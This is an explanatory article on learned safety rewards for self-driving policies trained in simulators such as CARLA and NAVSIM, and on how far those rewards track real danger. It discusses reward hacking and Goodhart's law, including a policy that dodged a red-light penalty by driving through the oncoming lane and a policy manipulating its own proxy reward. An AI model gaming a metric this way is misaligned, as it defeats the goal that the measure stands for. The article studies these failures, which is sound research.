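# Safety rewards learned in driving simulators: when they stop tracking real danger

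## What a learned safety reward is, and what it stands in for

A learned safety reward is a number that a trained model computes to rate how safely a vehicle is driving, or how safe a planned path would be. Developers of self-driving cars use these scores to train driving software and to compare versions of it. The models often learn in simulators, where crashes hurt nobody and the computer can record each collision exactly. The score is a proxy for real danger, which is the probability of harm on actual roads, weighted by its severity. Developers use a proxy because nobody can measure real danger directly for a single traffic situation. It is an open question whether the score still tracks real danger when it guides a real vehicle.

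### How a policy learns to drive

The policy is the program that drives the vehicle. It turns sensor frames into a planned path, or directly into steering and speed commands. Each frame is one image or scan from a camera or other sensor, and may be real or simulated.

Developers have two main ways to train a policy. In one, imitation learning, they record expert drivers and adjust the policy until its output matches what the expert did. The method appeals largely because nobody has to define good driving. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes its weakness. Training measures the policy's error in situations the expert visited, but on the road the policy's own small errors carry it into situations the expert never demonstrated, where errors can compound. For example, the policy must be able to steer back after the car drifts half a metre toward the kerb, but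 recordings of careful drivers contain few examples of that correction.

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving in the CARLA Simulator* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes the loop. At each time step, the policy observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The reward is a single number that has to reflect everything the developers want from the car. Training shifts the policy toward actions that increase the total reward over time, usually the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

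Developers can combine the two methods. *AXE* (2026), a technical report from a driving challenge, describes a policy trained first to imitate real driving logs and then in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that rebuilds scenes from real footage. The reward at each step multiplies route completion by a measure of how well the car lines up laterally, both between 0 and 1, and then subtracts penalties. One penalty changes from 0 to 1 when the car collides, leaves the road or crosses a boundary, and the episode ends.

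People wrote that reward by hand, as a formula. A reward model instead learns to produce a reward from frames, states or planned paths. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) built one that takes a short driving video and returns a single number. They trained it on clips from CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, and labelled each clip with the simulator's own penalty score. A simulator stores the position of every car and pedestrian, so a formula can count collisions exactly. A real car has only its sensors, but a model that has learned to predict the score from simulator video could, in principle, also score real video, where no exact record exists.

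In open loop, an evaluator scores one plan, and the plan has no effect on what the policy sees later. In closed loop, each action changes the next frame. The half-metre drift toward the kerb shows up only in closed loop, because the policy then has to continue from wherever its earlier actions put the car.

### Why the danger comes from a simulator

Serious crashes are very rare per mile. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety agency, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. That is about one death every 91 million miles, or some 7,000 years of driving for someone who covers 13,000 miles a year. Even a very large archive of ordinary driving therefore holds few examples of the events that matter most for a safety score. It mostly shows competent people avoiding trouble. Yang and colleagues point out that a model trained on such recordings alone tends to predict a safe outcome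 even when it is given a dangerous steering command.

Developers also can't fill the gap by staging crashes in traffic, but they can stage them in the CARLA simulator. Yang and colleagues collected tailgating accidents there by having a car disable its brakes and apply full throttle behind another vehicle. Reinforcement learning increases the need for simulation, because a policy that learns by trial and error must be allowed to make mistakes.

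The term "simulator" covers several kinds of system. *PerlAD* (2026) distinguishes game-engine simulators from platforms that reconstruct sensor data. CARLA is a game-engine simulator. It runs on Unreal Engine 4, and its server renders the scene and computes the vehicle physics, including wheel friction and suspension. AlpaSim works from reconstructions. Yang and colleagues use a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action, in this case as video. Some simulators render no frames. They give the policy a real frame, then move boxes on a map to work out what its plan would have led to.

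### Four places where the signal can come loose

A learned safety reward is several steps removed from real danger. The simulator renders frames in place of camera images and simulates events in place of real traffic. A formula turns those events into a label, the reward model learns to predict the label, and the policy is trained to increase the prediction. The reward can stop tracking real danger because of the frames, the events, the label or the optimisation.

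*NAVSIM* (2024) points out that sensor data rendered with computer graphics differs from real sensor data both in how the scene looks and in how the sensors behave. If a simulator never renders the glare of a low sun on wet asphalt, a reward model trained only on its images could rate a real street as empty and safe while a cyclist rides inside the glare.

A simulator can get events wrong even when its images are perfect. Tyres may grip too well, other drivers may be too polite, or a whole class of accident may be missing. To produce bad driving, Yang and colleagues scripted four manoeuvres: slight turns, hard turns, forced lane changes and tailgating. In all four, the hazard starts with the car's own mistake. A reward model trained on such clips may therefore have few examples of hazards that other drivers cause, such as a drunk driver crossing the centre line.

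The label, too, is only a penalty formula that somebody chose. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) finds that a common formula is also the simplest, a fixed penalty for any collision. A bump at parking speed then receives the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some researchers base the penalty on collision damage instead, but the review notes that damage is extremely difficult to calculate outside a simulator. Others scale the penalty with the square of the car's speed at impact, so it at least rises with the energy of the crash.

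Optimisation is different in kind because it changes which situations arise. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) observes that training a policy against a learned reward model shifts the data, so a model that is accurate on the situations it was fitted on can still steer the policy badly when the policy moves on to others. If a score falls only when the car comes within 0.9 seconds of a collision, for example, a policy gains nothing from a wider margin and may make more progress with a narrower one. Training can therefore leave it repeatedly passing other cars at one second from a collision. Ordinary drivers rarely do this, so the reward model's training data contains few examples of it. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency among plans for real scenes, where those with high rewards are often right at the edge of the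 safety limits.

Faults in the frames, events or label can make a score wrong even when people use it only for measurement. The optimisation problem appears when someone trains or selects on the score. It makes the other faults worse, because a search for high scores will also find cases where the score is too high by mistake.

### The CARLA infraction score

CARLA's public leaderboard supplies one of the two scoring formulas that matter most here. A car drives a set route, and the leaderboard counts what it does wrong. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the infraction penalty for a route is

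P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ·nⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is a coefficient for how serious that type is. A clean drive has P = 1, and every infraction pulls P down toward 0. The final driving score is P times the percentage of the route completed. Until March 2025 the leaderboard multiplied factors instead, one factor for each infraction, as CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets out. The table compares the two for a single infraction.

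| Infraction | Coefficient c (version 2.1) | P after one infraction (2.1) | P after one infraction (2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

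In version 2.1, driving too slowly for the surrounding traffic also carries a penalty of up to 0.4, with speed checked at every quarter of the route. Distance driven off the road earns no credit.

The old and new formulas give nearly the same score for one infraction, but their scores diverge as infractions accumulate. CARLA says it changed the formula because entrants had worked out that they could score higher by stopping partway than by finishing. Under the old rule, a car that hits another vehicle once in every tenth of the route scores 20 × 0.6² = 7.2 if it stops after two tenths and 100 × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.6 if it finishes. Under the new rule, finishing scores higher, with 100/8 = 12.5 compared with 20/2.4 = 8.3 for stopping.

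The formula is a limited measure of danger. No coefficient depends on the speed of impact, so hitting a pedestrian halves the score whether the car is moving at walking pace or at 60 km/h. Passing a cyclist with ten centimetres to spare does not lower the score. A car that hits one pedestrian and completes the route gets 50 points, the same as a car that drives half the route without incident. These limits are reasonable in a competition, which is meant to rank entrants, but they become more serious when researchers train a reward model to use the score as its definition of safe driving, as Yang and colleagues do.

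### The NAVSIM score

The other formula is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS, from the NAVSIM benchmark. NAVSIM is one of the simulators that draw no frames. The policy receives real sensor data from a recorded drive and commits to a single four-second plan. The simulator then moves the car along that plan while every other road user follows the path it took in the recording, whatever the car does. The result is a score between 0 and 1:

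PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, give the exact rules for each term:

- NC, no at-fault collision, is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits one static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 otherwise.
- DAC, drivable area compliance, is 1 if the whole car stays on lanes, intersections or parking areas, and 0 if any corner leaves them.
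- EP, ego progress, runs from 0 to 1. It divides the distance the car covers along its route by the distance that a rule-based reference planner judges safely possible.
- TTC, time to collision, comes from projecting the car forward at constant speed and heading. It is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.9 seconds from a collision, and 0 if it does not.
- C, comfort, is 1 if acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and similar quantities stay within set thresholds, and 0 if any of them does not.

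The score multiplies NC and DAC by a weighted average of the other terms, so hitting a pedestrian or leaving the road brings it to 0 however good the rest of the plan is. A slightly overcautious plan that covers 80% of the possible distance and is otherwise perfect has EP = 0.8 and scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.917. A plan that makes full progress but at some moment comes within 0.9 seconds of another car has TTC = 0 and scores (5 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.583. A car that stands still on an open road, with EP = 0 and everything else at 1, also scores 7/12, or 0.583. The near-collision and the pointless wait score the same because progress and time to collision have equal weight, and both score not far above the 0.5 for knocking over a cone.

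The formula applies to one scene at a time, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying it to averages. If a policy causes a collision in one scene and leaves the road in another, it scores 0 in both. But averaging NC and DAC across the two scenes first gives 0.5 for each, and the formula would then give a score of up to 0.25.

Dauner and colleagues tried to include a red-light term in PDMS but dropped it because errors in the recorded light states produced false violations by the human drivers. The extended version, EPDMS, whose formula *SparseDriveV2* (2026) reproduces, adds traffic lights and driving direction as further multipliers, and lane keeping and a second comfort term to the average. PDMS also misses some dangers because the other traffic replays a fixed recording. A car behind cannot brake for the test car, so the rules do not blame the test car for most collisions from the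 rear. A plan that pulls out sharply in front of faster traffic can therefore keep NC = 1 even if the car behind hits it. *NAVSIM* states that a high PDMS does not always imply good closed-loop driving, and recommends also using simulators such as CARLA.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The CARLA entrants who stopped early had run into a problem that economists already knew. In 1975 Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Karwowski and colleagues quote the more familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the usual picture from reinforcement learning, raising the proxy reward improves the true objective for a while, but further training then makes it worse. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises but the true objective ends up worse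 than it was under some reference policy. The formal results come with the traffic experiments, where researchers know both the proxy reward and the true objective.

"Goodhart's law" covers several mechanisms that need different remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them, using G for the goal and M for the metric that stands in for it. In driving, G would be real safety and M would be the score.

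Noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. Let M = G + error, where the error averages zero, and pick the plan with the highest M out of a thousand candidates. That plan is probably good, but its error probably also raised its score. If G and the error are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, the expected true value of a plan is half its score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. It is also the mildest of the four. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of artificial agents, calls it the easiest to beat, because anyone who knows the size of the error can adjust for it.

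Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads outside the range in which anyone checked the metric. Sometimes the metric is a simplification that holds only within that range. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, yet a straight line fits it well between 30 and 50 km/h. Extended to 120 km/h, that line gives little more than half the true distance, so a planner that drives as fast as the line permits will end up at the speeds where the line is most wrong. In other cases, the relationship between the metric and safety changes outside the range. Slower driving generally means less harm on city streets, so a reward model fitted on city data might score the slowest car highest, even on a motorway, where a car driving at 30 km/h is a hazard. *Embedded Agency* considers this variant harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the change can be abrupt and the earlier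 data contain no sign of it.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a metric in a way that breaks its link with the goal. Among human drivers, long following gaps may go with few crashes partly because attentive drivers both keep long gaps and crash less. A policy rewarded for long gaps will learn to keep them, and the extra room may help a little, but the policy gets no better at noticing a child between parked cars. In a cruder form, someone sets the metric directly. For example, a developer who narrows the definition of an at-fault collision raises the score without changing anything on the road.

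Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with aims of its own. The early stoppers on CARLA's leaderboard are an example. The organisers wanted better driving, but the engineers who entered wanted a high rank, and the formula let them get it without better driving. Manheim and Garrabrant call such incentive problems cobra effects, after the story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, applies the term "adversarial Goodhart" to a policy that itself actively manipulates the proxy, and cautions that the regular patterns it measured may break down once policies can do that.

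## A reward model trained on simulator video and used on real roads

Yang and colleagues built ReSim to judge driving in real scenes with a reward learned entirely in a simulator. A world model takes a planned path and a few frames from a real camera, and generates a video of what the camera would record along that path. A reward model called Video2Reward then turns the video into a single number. Video2Reward was trained only on clips from the CARLA simulator, so every crash it learned from was simulated. This design lets researchers estimate how a bad plan would end without driving it.

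### From a planned path to a score

The world model takes nine frames of front-camera video, about a second's worth, and eight waypoints that describe where the car should be over the next four seconds. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a video remains. Yang and colleagues adapted it from CogVideoX, a general text-to-video generator, and added an encoder that lets the waypoints steer the result. The score is meaningful only if the video shows the car following the given path and the surroundings responding as they would on the road. If the plan runs into a parked van but the generated car slides past it, Video2Reward will score an outcome that the plan would not produce.

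Video2Reward shrinks each frame to 224 × 224 pixels and passes it through DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels, which converts the image into numbers, called features, that describe its content. Yang and colleagues froze DINOv2, so training on CARLA could not change those features. A network free to adapt might have learned to rely on CARLA's textures and lighting. Freezing reduces that risk, but for the reward to work on real roads, a simulated cyclist and a real one must still produce similar features. Shrinking the frames may also lose small objects. The generated frames are 896 pixels wide, so a distant pedestrian 12 pixels across shrinks to 3.

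A small prediction head then combines the features across the image and across time, and outputs the reward. It needs several frames because a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving. Yang and colleagues trained this head on 35,000 CARLA clips to reproduce the infraction score. Its training carries over to real roads only if the same visual pattern deserves the same penalty there as in CARLA. For example, if a car that fills the view and stays there nearly always means a rear-end collision in CARLA, the head could penalize normal driving in a real traffic jam.

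The head learned from video rendered by CARLA, but in real scenes it receives video generated by the world model, including any glitches. Even if it reproduced the infraction score perfectly, it would not account for impact speed or near misses, because the score doesn't.

### Ranking paths in real scenes

In one test, Yang and colleagues paired each expert path from successful drives in CARLA and NAVSIM with a path drawn at random from another scene. The reward model was supposed to score the expert path higher. Across 250 pairs, ReSim with Video2Reward did this more reliably than the rival reward models, in both real and simulated scenes.

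This is a fairly easy test, because a random path from another scene often fits the new scene very badly, such as a left turn in the middle of a bridge. Yang and colleagues also assumed that the random path was the worse one, although some random paths must have been harmless. Strange paths probably also produce strange videos. If the world model generates more glitches when the car does something unusual, Video2Reward could rank the pair correctly by reacting to the glitches, without detecting any danger.

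The other test is harder. Yang and colleagues picked 300 challenging NAVSIM scenes in which one of two existing planners, Transfuser and LTF, succeeded and the other failed, as judged by PDMS. The system had to choose which plan to follow. The table gives the scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| How the path is chosen | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Always LTF | 47.2 |
| Always Transfuser | 47.7 |
| Reward from Vista, an earlier world model | 59.2 |
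| Average of the two paths | 66.8 |
| ReSim, world model trained without CARLA clips | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 74.1 |
| Perfect choice | 94.2 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the choice was right. The two planners' scores add up to 94.9, and perfect choice would score 94.2, so the failing plans average about 0.7. Because a wrong choice scores almost nothing, a score of 74.1 corresponds to picking the right plan in about 79% of scenes. Choosing at random would be right in 50%, and Vista, which derives its reward from how uncertain its own predictions are, is right in about 63%.

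A reward learned from CARLA crashes contains useful information about real scenes, which was not obvious in advance. It is still wrong in about one scene in five, on a set where every scene has one failing plan out of two. Averaging the two paths, which requires no estimate of danger, scores within eight points of the learned reward.

The scenes are real, but nobody drove the failing plans. NAVSIM's simulator scored them, so the test measures how well a reward learned from one simulator's penalties agrees with another simulator's score. A failure can be a collision or just a corner of the car leaving the drivable area, and a single average does not separate the two. A reward model that detected kerbs well and cyclists poorly could still get a good average.

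### Near misses and real crashes

Both tests compare a good path with one that is clearly bad, or presumed to be. They contain no recordings of actual crashes and no category for close calls. Çakar, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) tried a similar reward model on crashes and close calls in *RELACS*, a research poster that shares two authors with ReSim. They trained the model on CARLA clips of expert driving and clips in which the car goes left, right or straight on, or fails to brake. Given a video segment, it predicts several quantities, including the infraction penalty and the distance covered. They then applied it to existing YouTube videos of real driving, so no world model was needed and any error came from the reward model itself.

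Expert driving received an average reward of 0.92, near crashes 0.82 and crashes 0.54. The order is right, and the average for crashes is clearly lower. Vista's reward barely distinguished the three groups, with averages of 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87. These results are probably the most direct evidence that a reward trained only on CARLA video can detect real crashes.

The result for near crashes is less encouraging. They score only 0.10 below expert driving but 0.28 above crashes. Often only luck keeps a near crash from being a crash, so it should count heavily in an estimate of danger. But the CARLA penalty ignores near misses, so training on it does little to teach a model to score them lower.

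The model also scored the worst driving too high even in the simulator. On CARLA test clips with a true score below 0.2, its average prediction was 0.37. On clips with a true score between 0.8 and 1, it averaged 0.89, which is about right. Models trained on noisy examples often pull their predictions toward the middle, and here that means the most dangerous clips are overrated the most. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.80 on the CARLA clips and 0.66 on the YouTube clips, though these are not strictly comparable because the YouTube clips fall into only three categories. The score of 0.54 for crashes is also an average, so individual crashes could have scored high.

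The YouTube videos are recordings of crashes that had already happened. A planner needs the score before it acts, so the crash has to appear in a predicted video.

### World models that leave out the crash

A world model trained only on competent driving tends to predict safe outcomes for dangerous actions because its data contain few unsafe outcomes. Whenever a recorded car approaches a stopped lorry, the driver brakes or steers around it, so the model has no example of a car that keeps going. Given a path straight through the lorry, the model can show the car braking instead of following the path, or show the lorry drifting out of the way. Yang and colleagues found both kinds of error in earlier models. Some did not follow the commanded path, and others followed it but produced an inconsistent scene.

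In either case the video shows no crash. Even a perfect reward model would give it a high score, because the driving it shows is safe. These errors mostly make dangerous plans look safer, so averaging over many predicted videos would not cancel them out.

To fix this, Yang and colleagues added bad driving to the world model's training data. They combined 88,000 CARLA clips with 85,000 from NAVSIM and 4 million from online driving videos. In about half of the CARLA clips, a rule-based driver called PDM-Lite completes its drive normally. In the rest, PDM-Lite drives for one second, followed by four seconds of a scripted bad manoeuvre with randomly chosen steering angles and speeds. Clips with deliberately bad driving therefore make up only about 1% of the total.

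They also hid the path during training for half of the NAVSIM clips, so that the model would learn to predict ordinary driving without one, but they never hid it for CARLA clips. The earlier frames give no sign that a car is about to swerve off the road, so a model trained to predict swerves without being told the path might start adding them to normal driving.

To see whether the CARLA clips helped, Yang and colleagues trained a version without them and tested both versions on 540 samples from the Waymo Open dataset, which neither had seen in training. They used a separate model to estimate the car's apparent path in each generated video, then measured how far it was from the requested path. The average error was 1.18 without the CARLA clips and 0.86 with them. The error was 0.58 even on real video, so much of the remaining error comes from the measuring model. This is a clear improvement,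 but the requested paths were ones human drivers had taken, so most were safe.

Yang and colleagues had no recordings of dangerous paths to compare the videos with, so they asked 15 people 40 questions each about videos from Vista and the two versions of ReSim. The full ReSim won the most votes for realism and for following the path. But people can judge whether a car followed its path better than they can judge whether the other driver would have braked in time or how hard the impact would have been.

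The planner test is a more practical measure. By the same rough estimate as before, adding the CARLA clips raised the share of correct choices from about 74% to 79%, or about 14 scenes out of 300. That difference could be partly due to chance. Most of the useful signal was present without the clips, which suggests that even a world model trained on safe driving could depict many of the failures in those scenes.

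The remedy is also incomplete. Yang and colleagues show that ReSim still fails in some cases, including one where a car passes through a parapet, the low wall at the edge of a bridge or road. This is the same problem again, since a real car would have hit the wall. They also report that hidden objects change when they reappear, and warn that the model may invent things in scenes with many road users. ReSim uses only a front camera, so its video doesn't show a motorcycle coming up from behind.

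Real recordings can't show how accurate such predictions are, because each drive has only one outcome. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) describes a benchmark built in CARLA, which runs the same situation three times: as it originally happened, with a different action by the test car, and without the event that caused the trouble, such as a car pulling out of a side street. The world model receives 15 frames of shared history and predicts the next 10, which can be compared with what happened in the simulator after the alternative action. The benchmark therefore provides a correct outcome for actions not taken, but only for CARLA's vehicles, which follow scripted motions.

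Other researchers have explicitly aimed for a balanced world model. *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act* (2026) cites AD-R1, a 2026 paper by Yan, Tang and colleagues on reinforcement learning with "impartial world models", a phrase from its title. An impartial model here would be one that predicts a crash, when the action leads to one, as readily as it predicts a safe outcome.

### Training a policy inside the prediction

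Yang and colleagues used their reward only to choose between two finished plans, and left training a policy on it to future work. Errors in the reward would matter much more in training. An undeserved high score affects a choice between two plans only if one of them receives it, but a policy in training tries enough actions to find even rare errors. If generated cars can pass through parapets, for instance, a policy may learn that cutting a corner across a bridge is quick and harmless.

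Speed was one obstacle, because ReSim takes two minutes on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip, to generate four seconds of video. A million trials would occupy one chip for nearly four years. *DreamerAD* (2026) reports a method that speeds up its world model's predictions 80 times. The model predicts compressed internal features, and a policy learns inside it from a learned reward. In the examples shown, the trained policy stops behind stationary vehicles and avoids a kerb that the imitation-trained version hit. The main result is an EPDMS of 87.7 on NAVSIM, so the evidence that the policy became safer is again a simulated score. Yang and colleagues also cite *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), by Goff and colleagues at the driver-assistance company comma.ai, as an example of using a world model as a training environment.

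Policies can exploit gaps in simulators. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a case where the stop line at a red light covered only the lane entering the junction. The policy learned to avoid the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line into the junction. On a real road, this would be much more dangerous than running the light.

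Once somebody notices a gap like that, an engineer can extend the line. A learned world model is harder to repair. In ReSim's videos the wall sometimes fails to stop the car, and there is no rule about parapets to correct because two billion parameters together produce the video. More training clips of cars hitting walls might help, but the developers would first have to know that walls were the problem.

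### Learning the score from real images

Another approach avoids generating video. *IRL-VLA* (Jiang, Heng and colleagues, 2025), led by researchers at Bosch, trains a "Reward World Model" that takes real images from several cameras and a planned path, and directly predicts the scores NAVSIM's simulator would give that path. The model has one output for each of eight parts of EPDMS, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. It omits the ninth, a second comfort measure, because computing it takes two simulations per scene.

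The model needed to train on bad paths as well as good ones, so the researchers kept the unfinished paths that their diffusion-based planner produces on the way to a final plan, grouped human drives into 32 to 8,192 typical patterns, and started the car from different positions in each scene. NAVSIM's simulator scored all the resulting paths, and the model learned to reproduce its scores. The name refers to inverse reinforcement learning, which usually means inferring a reward from expert behavior rather than learning to match a simulator's scores.

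Jiang and colleagues say that the model mitigates the sim-to-real gap by building on real-world demonstrations. This is fair for the images, because the model learns from real camera frames and later receives real camera frames as input. Unlike Video2Reward, it doesn't have to generalize from rendered cyclists to real ones.

Training on real images closes the visual gap between simulator and road, but the events and labels are still simulated. A model that reproduces NAVSIM's scores perfectly also reproduces their errors. For example, the scores don't count the car as at fault when it pulls out and faster traffic hits it from behind.

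Unlike Yang and colleagues, the Bosch team trained a policy against its learned reward. They started from a policy that imitated human drivers, then used reinforcement learning with an imitation term to keep the policy from drifting too far from human driving. They tried three weights for that term. The table shows how NAVSIM's simulator scored the policies on its difficult "navhard" scenes. Higher numbers are better in every column.

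| Policy | No at-fault collision | Stays on road | Progress | Time to collision | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.3 | 92.4 | 83.9 | 97.1 | 74.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, imitation weight 1.0 | 97.0 | 91.1 | 96.7 | 94.9 | 73.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, imitation weight 0.5 | 96.9 | 91.3 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 74.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, imitation weight 0.1 | 96.7 | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 73.4 |

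Jiang and colleagues present the version with weight 0.5, which has the best total. Reinforcement learning raised that total by only half a point. Progress went up by more than 12 points, but the scores for collisions, road departure and time to collision all fell. The shortfall on collisions nearly doubled, from 1.7 to 3.1 points. With the other two weights, the total fell.

The evaluation set has only 136 scenes, so the extra collisions may amount to a few events. Still, all three runs shifted toward faster and somewhat less careful driving. The formula for the learned reward may partly explain this. In EPDMS, a serious collision reduces the whole score to zero, but Jiang and colleagues write their learned reward as a weighted sum. If their code does the same, a policy can partly make up for a collision with extra progress.

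### Scoring a path against a forecast

*WPT* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from a separate group working with Huawei, takes its labels from a world model's forecast. The model predicts which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied, or where other vehicles and lanes will be. A formula modelled on PDMS then scores each candidate path against that prediction. The collision score is 0 if the path crosses space forecast to be occupied and 1 otherwise. A reward model learns to predict these scores, along with a second reward for staying close to what a human driver did. A smaller policy then learns from the best paths and can run in real time without the world model.

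An over-optimistic forecast would do more damage here than in ReSim, because it would corrupt the training labels. If the forecast omits a pedestrian, the reward model learns that a path through that pedestrian is safe. The larger policy's collision rate was 0.11% whether the labels came from the forecast or from the recorded positions of other road users. This is reassuring for ordinary traffic. The test used nuScenes, a set of recorded human drives, with 150 validation scenes of 20 seconds sampled twice a second, or about 6,000 moments. A rate of 0.11% is six or seven of them. Sudden hazards are too rare in such a sample to show whether the forecast handles them.

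The same policy without the learned reward had a collision rate of 0.71%, so the reward made a considerable difference. But these are open-loop results. Jiang and colleagues also tested the method in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes, using a policy and world model trained on CARLA data. The driving score rose from 65.2 for their baseline to 79.2, and the share of routes completed without a collision or infraction rose from 34% to 55%. The comfort score fell from 23.4 to 16.4, which they attribute to a known trade-off with efficiency. They did not test the policy trained on real recordings in closed loop, so the closed-loop results cover only a policy trained and tested in the same simulator.

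## A language-image reward carried from a simulator to a full-size van

Researchers tested the rewards in the previous section on recordings and in simulators. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained two policies on such rewards in CARLA, froze them, and used them to drive a Ford E-Transit van on streets in Madison, Wisconsin. The policies differ mainly in their reward, so the trial gives some evidence about which reward better tracks danger on a real road.

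The same group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison designed both rewards, and both use CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a sentence. Video2Reward learned about danger from CARLA's penalty points, while CLIP learned from pictures and captions, so what it recognizes as a crash depends on how people describe images.

### Scoring a picture against a sentence

CLIP has two parts, called encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers, or vector, and the other turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training on captioned images brings the vectors of matching pairs closer together and pushes the others apart. The similarity of an image vector u and a sentence vector v is the cosine of the angle between them:

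sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A researcher can turn this into a reward without labeling any driving data, by writing a sentence that describes the goal and scoring each frame by its similarity to that sentence.

This works best when the goal is easy to picture, such as a carrot in a bowl. "Drive safely" doesn't correspond to any particular image. An earlier driving method, LORD, therefore described the thing to avoid, a collision, and gave a higher reward to frames that looked less like it. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-RL*, used a good sentence and a bad one together:

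R = ½·sim(image, "the road is clear with no car accidents") − ½·sim(image, "two cars have collided with each other on the road")

They used a large version of CLIP, trained on 2.3 billion image-caption pairs, and did not train it any further.

The values of R are small. Huang and colleagues cut them off below −0.03 and above 0, then stretch that range to run from 0 to 1. The result, R_norm, sets a target speed, and the policy earns reward for driving at that speed:

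v_target = R_norm × v_max

reward = (1 − |v − v_target| / v_max) × centring × heading × steadiness

The last three factors also run from 0 to 1 and measure whether the car is in the middle of its lane, points along the road and doesn't weave. The target is full speed when a frame's R is 0 or above, and a stop when it is −0.03 or below. Because the formula halves both similarities, a change of only 0.06 in the gap between them takes the target from a stop to full speed. A small error in CLIP's similarities can therefore change the target speed a great deal.

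The formula rewards the policy for matching its speed to the score. A car stopped in front of a wreck and a car at full speed on an empty road can both receive the maximum reward of 1. The policy therefore has little incentive to avoid dangerous situations, beyond the future reward it loses if a collision ends the episode.

Huang and colleagues plotted R for three kinds of failure in CARLA. R fell as the car ran into the back of another vehicle and dipped during a side collision. When the car left the road, R stayed nearly flat, because the image became less similar to both sentences. Neither sentence mentions leaving the road, so only the factors for lane position and heading could penalize the car for doing so. In a side collision, the smallest version of CLIP gave a nearly constant score of about −0.02, while the score from the largest fell to −0.14.

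The 2024 policy completed 93% of its test routes, but the only other road users were cars and there were no traffic lights. When the group later retrained it among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles, its success rate was 40%.

### Letting a larger model describe the hazard

Two fixed sentences about cars can't describe a pedestrian stepping off a kerb. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) kept the two-sentence score as a "static" part of the reward and added a "dynamic" part whose sentence changes with the scene.

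A small object detector, YOLOv8, first scans the front-camera frame for any of eleven kinds of object: people, bicycles, motorcycles and eight animals, from dogs to giraffes. If it finds one, it opens a gate. Qwen3-VL, a model with four billion parameters that reads both images and text, then looks at the last few frames and selects a description from a list of ten, such as "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". CLIP then compares the current frame with the chosen sentence:

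R_dynamic = g × [½·sim(frame, clear-road sentence) − ½·sim(frame, chosen sentence)]

Here g is 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is shut. Since the larger model picks a sentence that fits the scene, the term is usually negative when there is a hazard. Huang and colleagues add it to the static score, clip the total at limits such as −0.1 and 0.2, rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and set the target speed as before. They also apply a large penalty for collisions.

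If the static score is 0 and the maximum speed is 35 km/h, the target speed with the gate shut is a third of the maximum, about 12 km/h. If a pedestrian then appears and the frame's similarity to the pedestrian sentence is 0.10 higher than to the clear-road sentence, the dynamic term is −0.05 and the target speed drops to about 6 km/h.

The gate saves computing time and also seems to improve the reward. In a run without it, where the larger model described every frame, the success rate fell from 57% to 30%. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the model inventing risks, such as a vehicle that might suddenly appear on a clear road.

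But the gate also limits what the reward can detect. The eleven triggers include no cars, traffic cones or road signs, and none of the ten sentences mentions a stop sign. If a lorry cuts in or a ladder lies on the road, the gate will probably stay shut, and the policy will get only the static score, which is essentially VLM-RL's reward.

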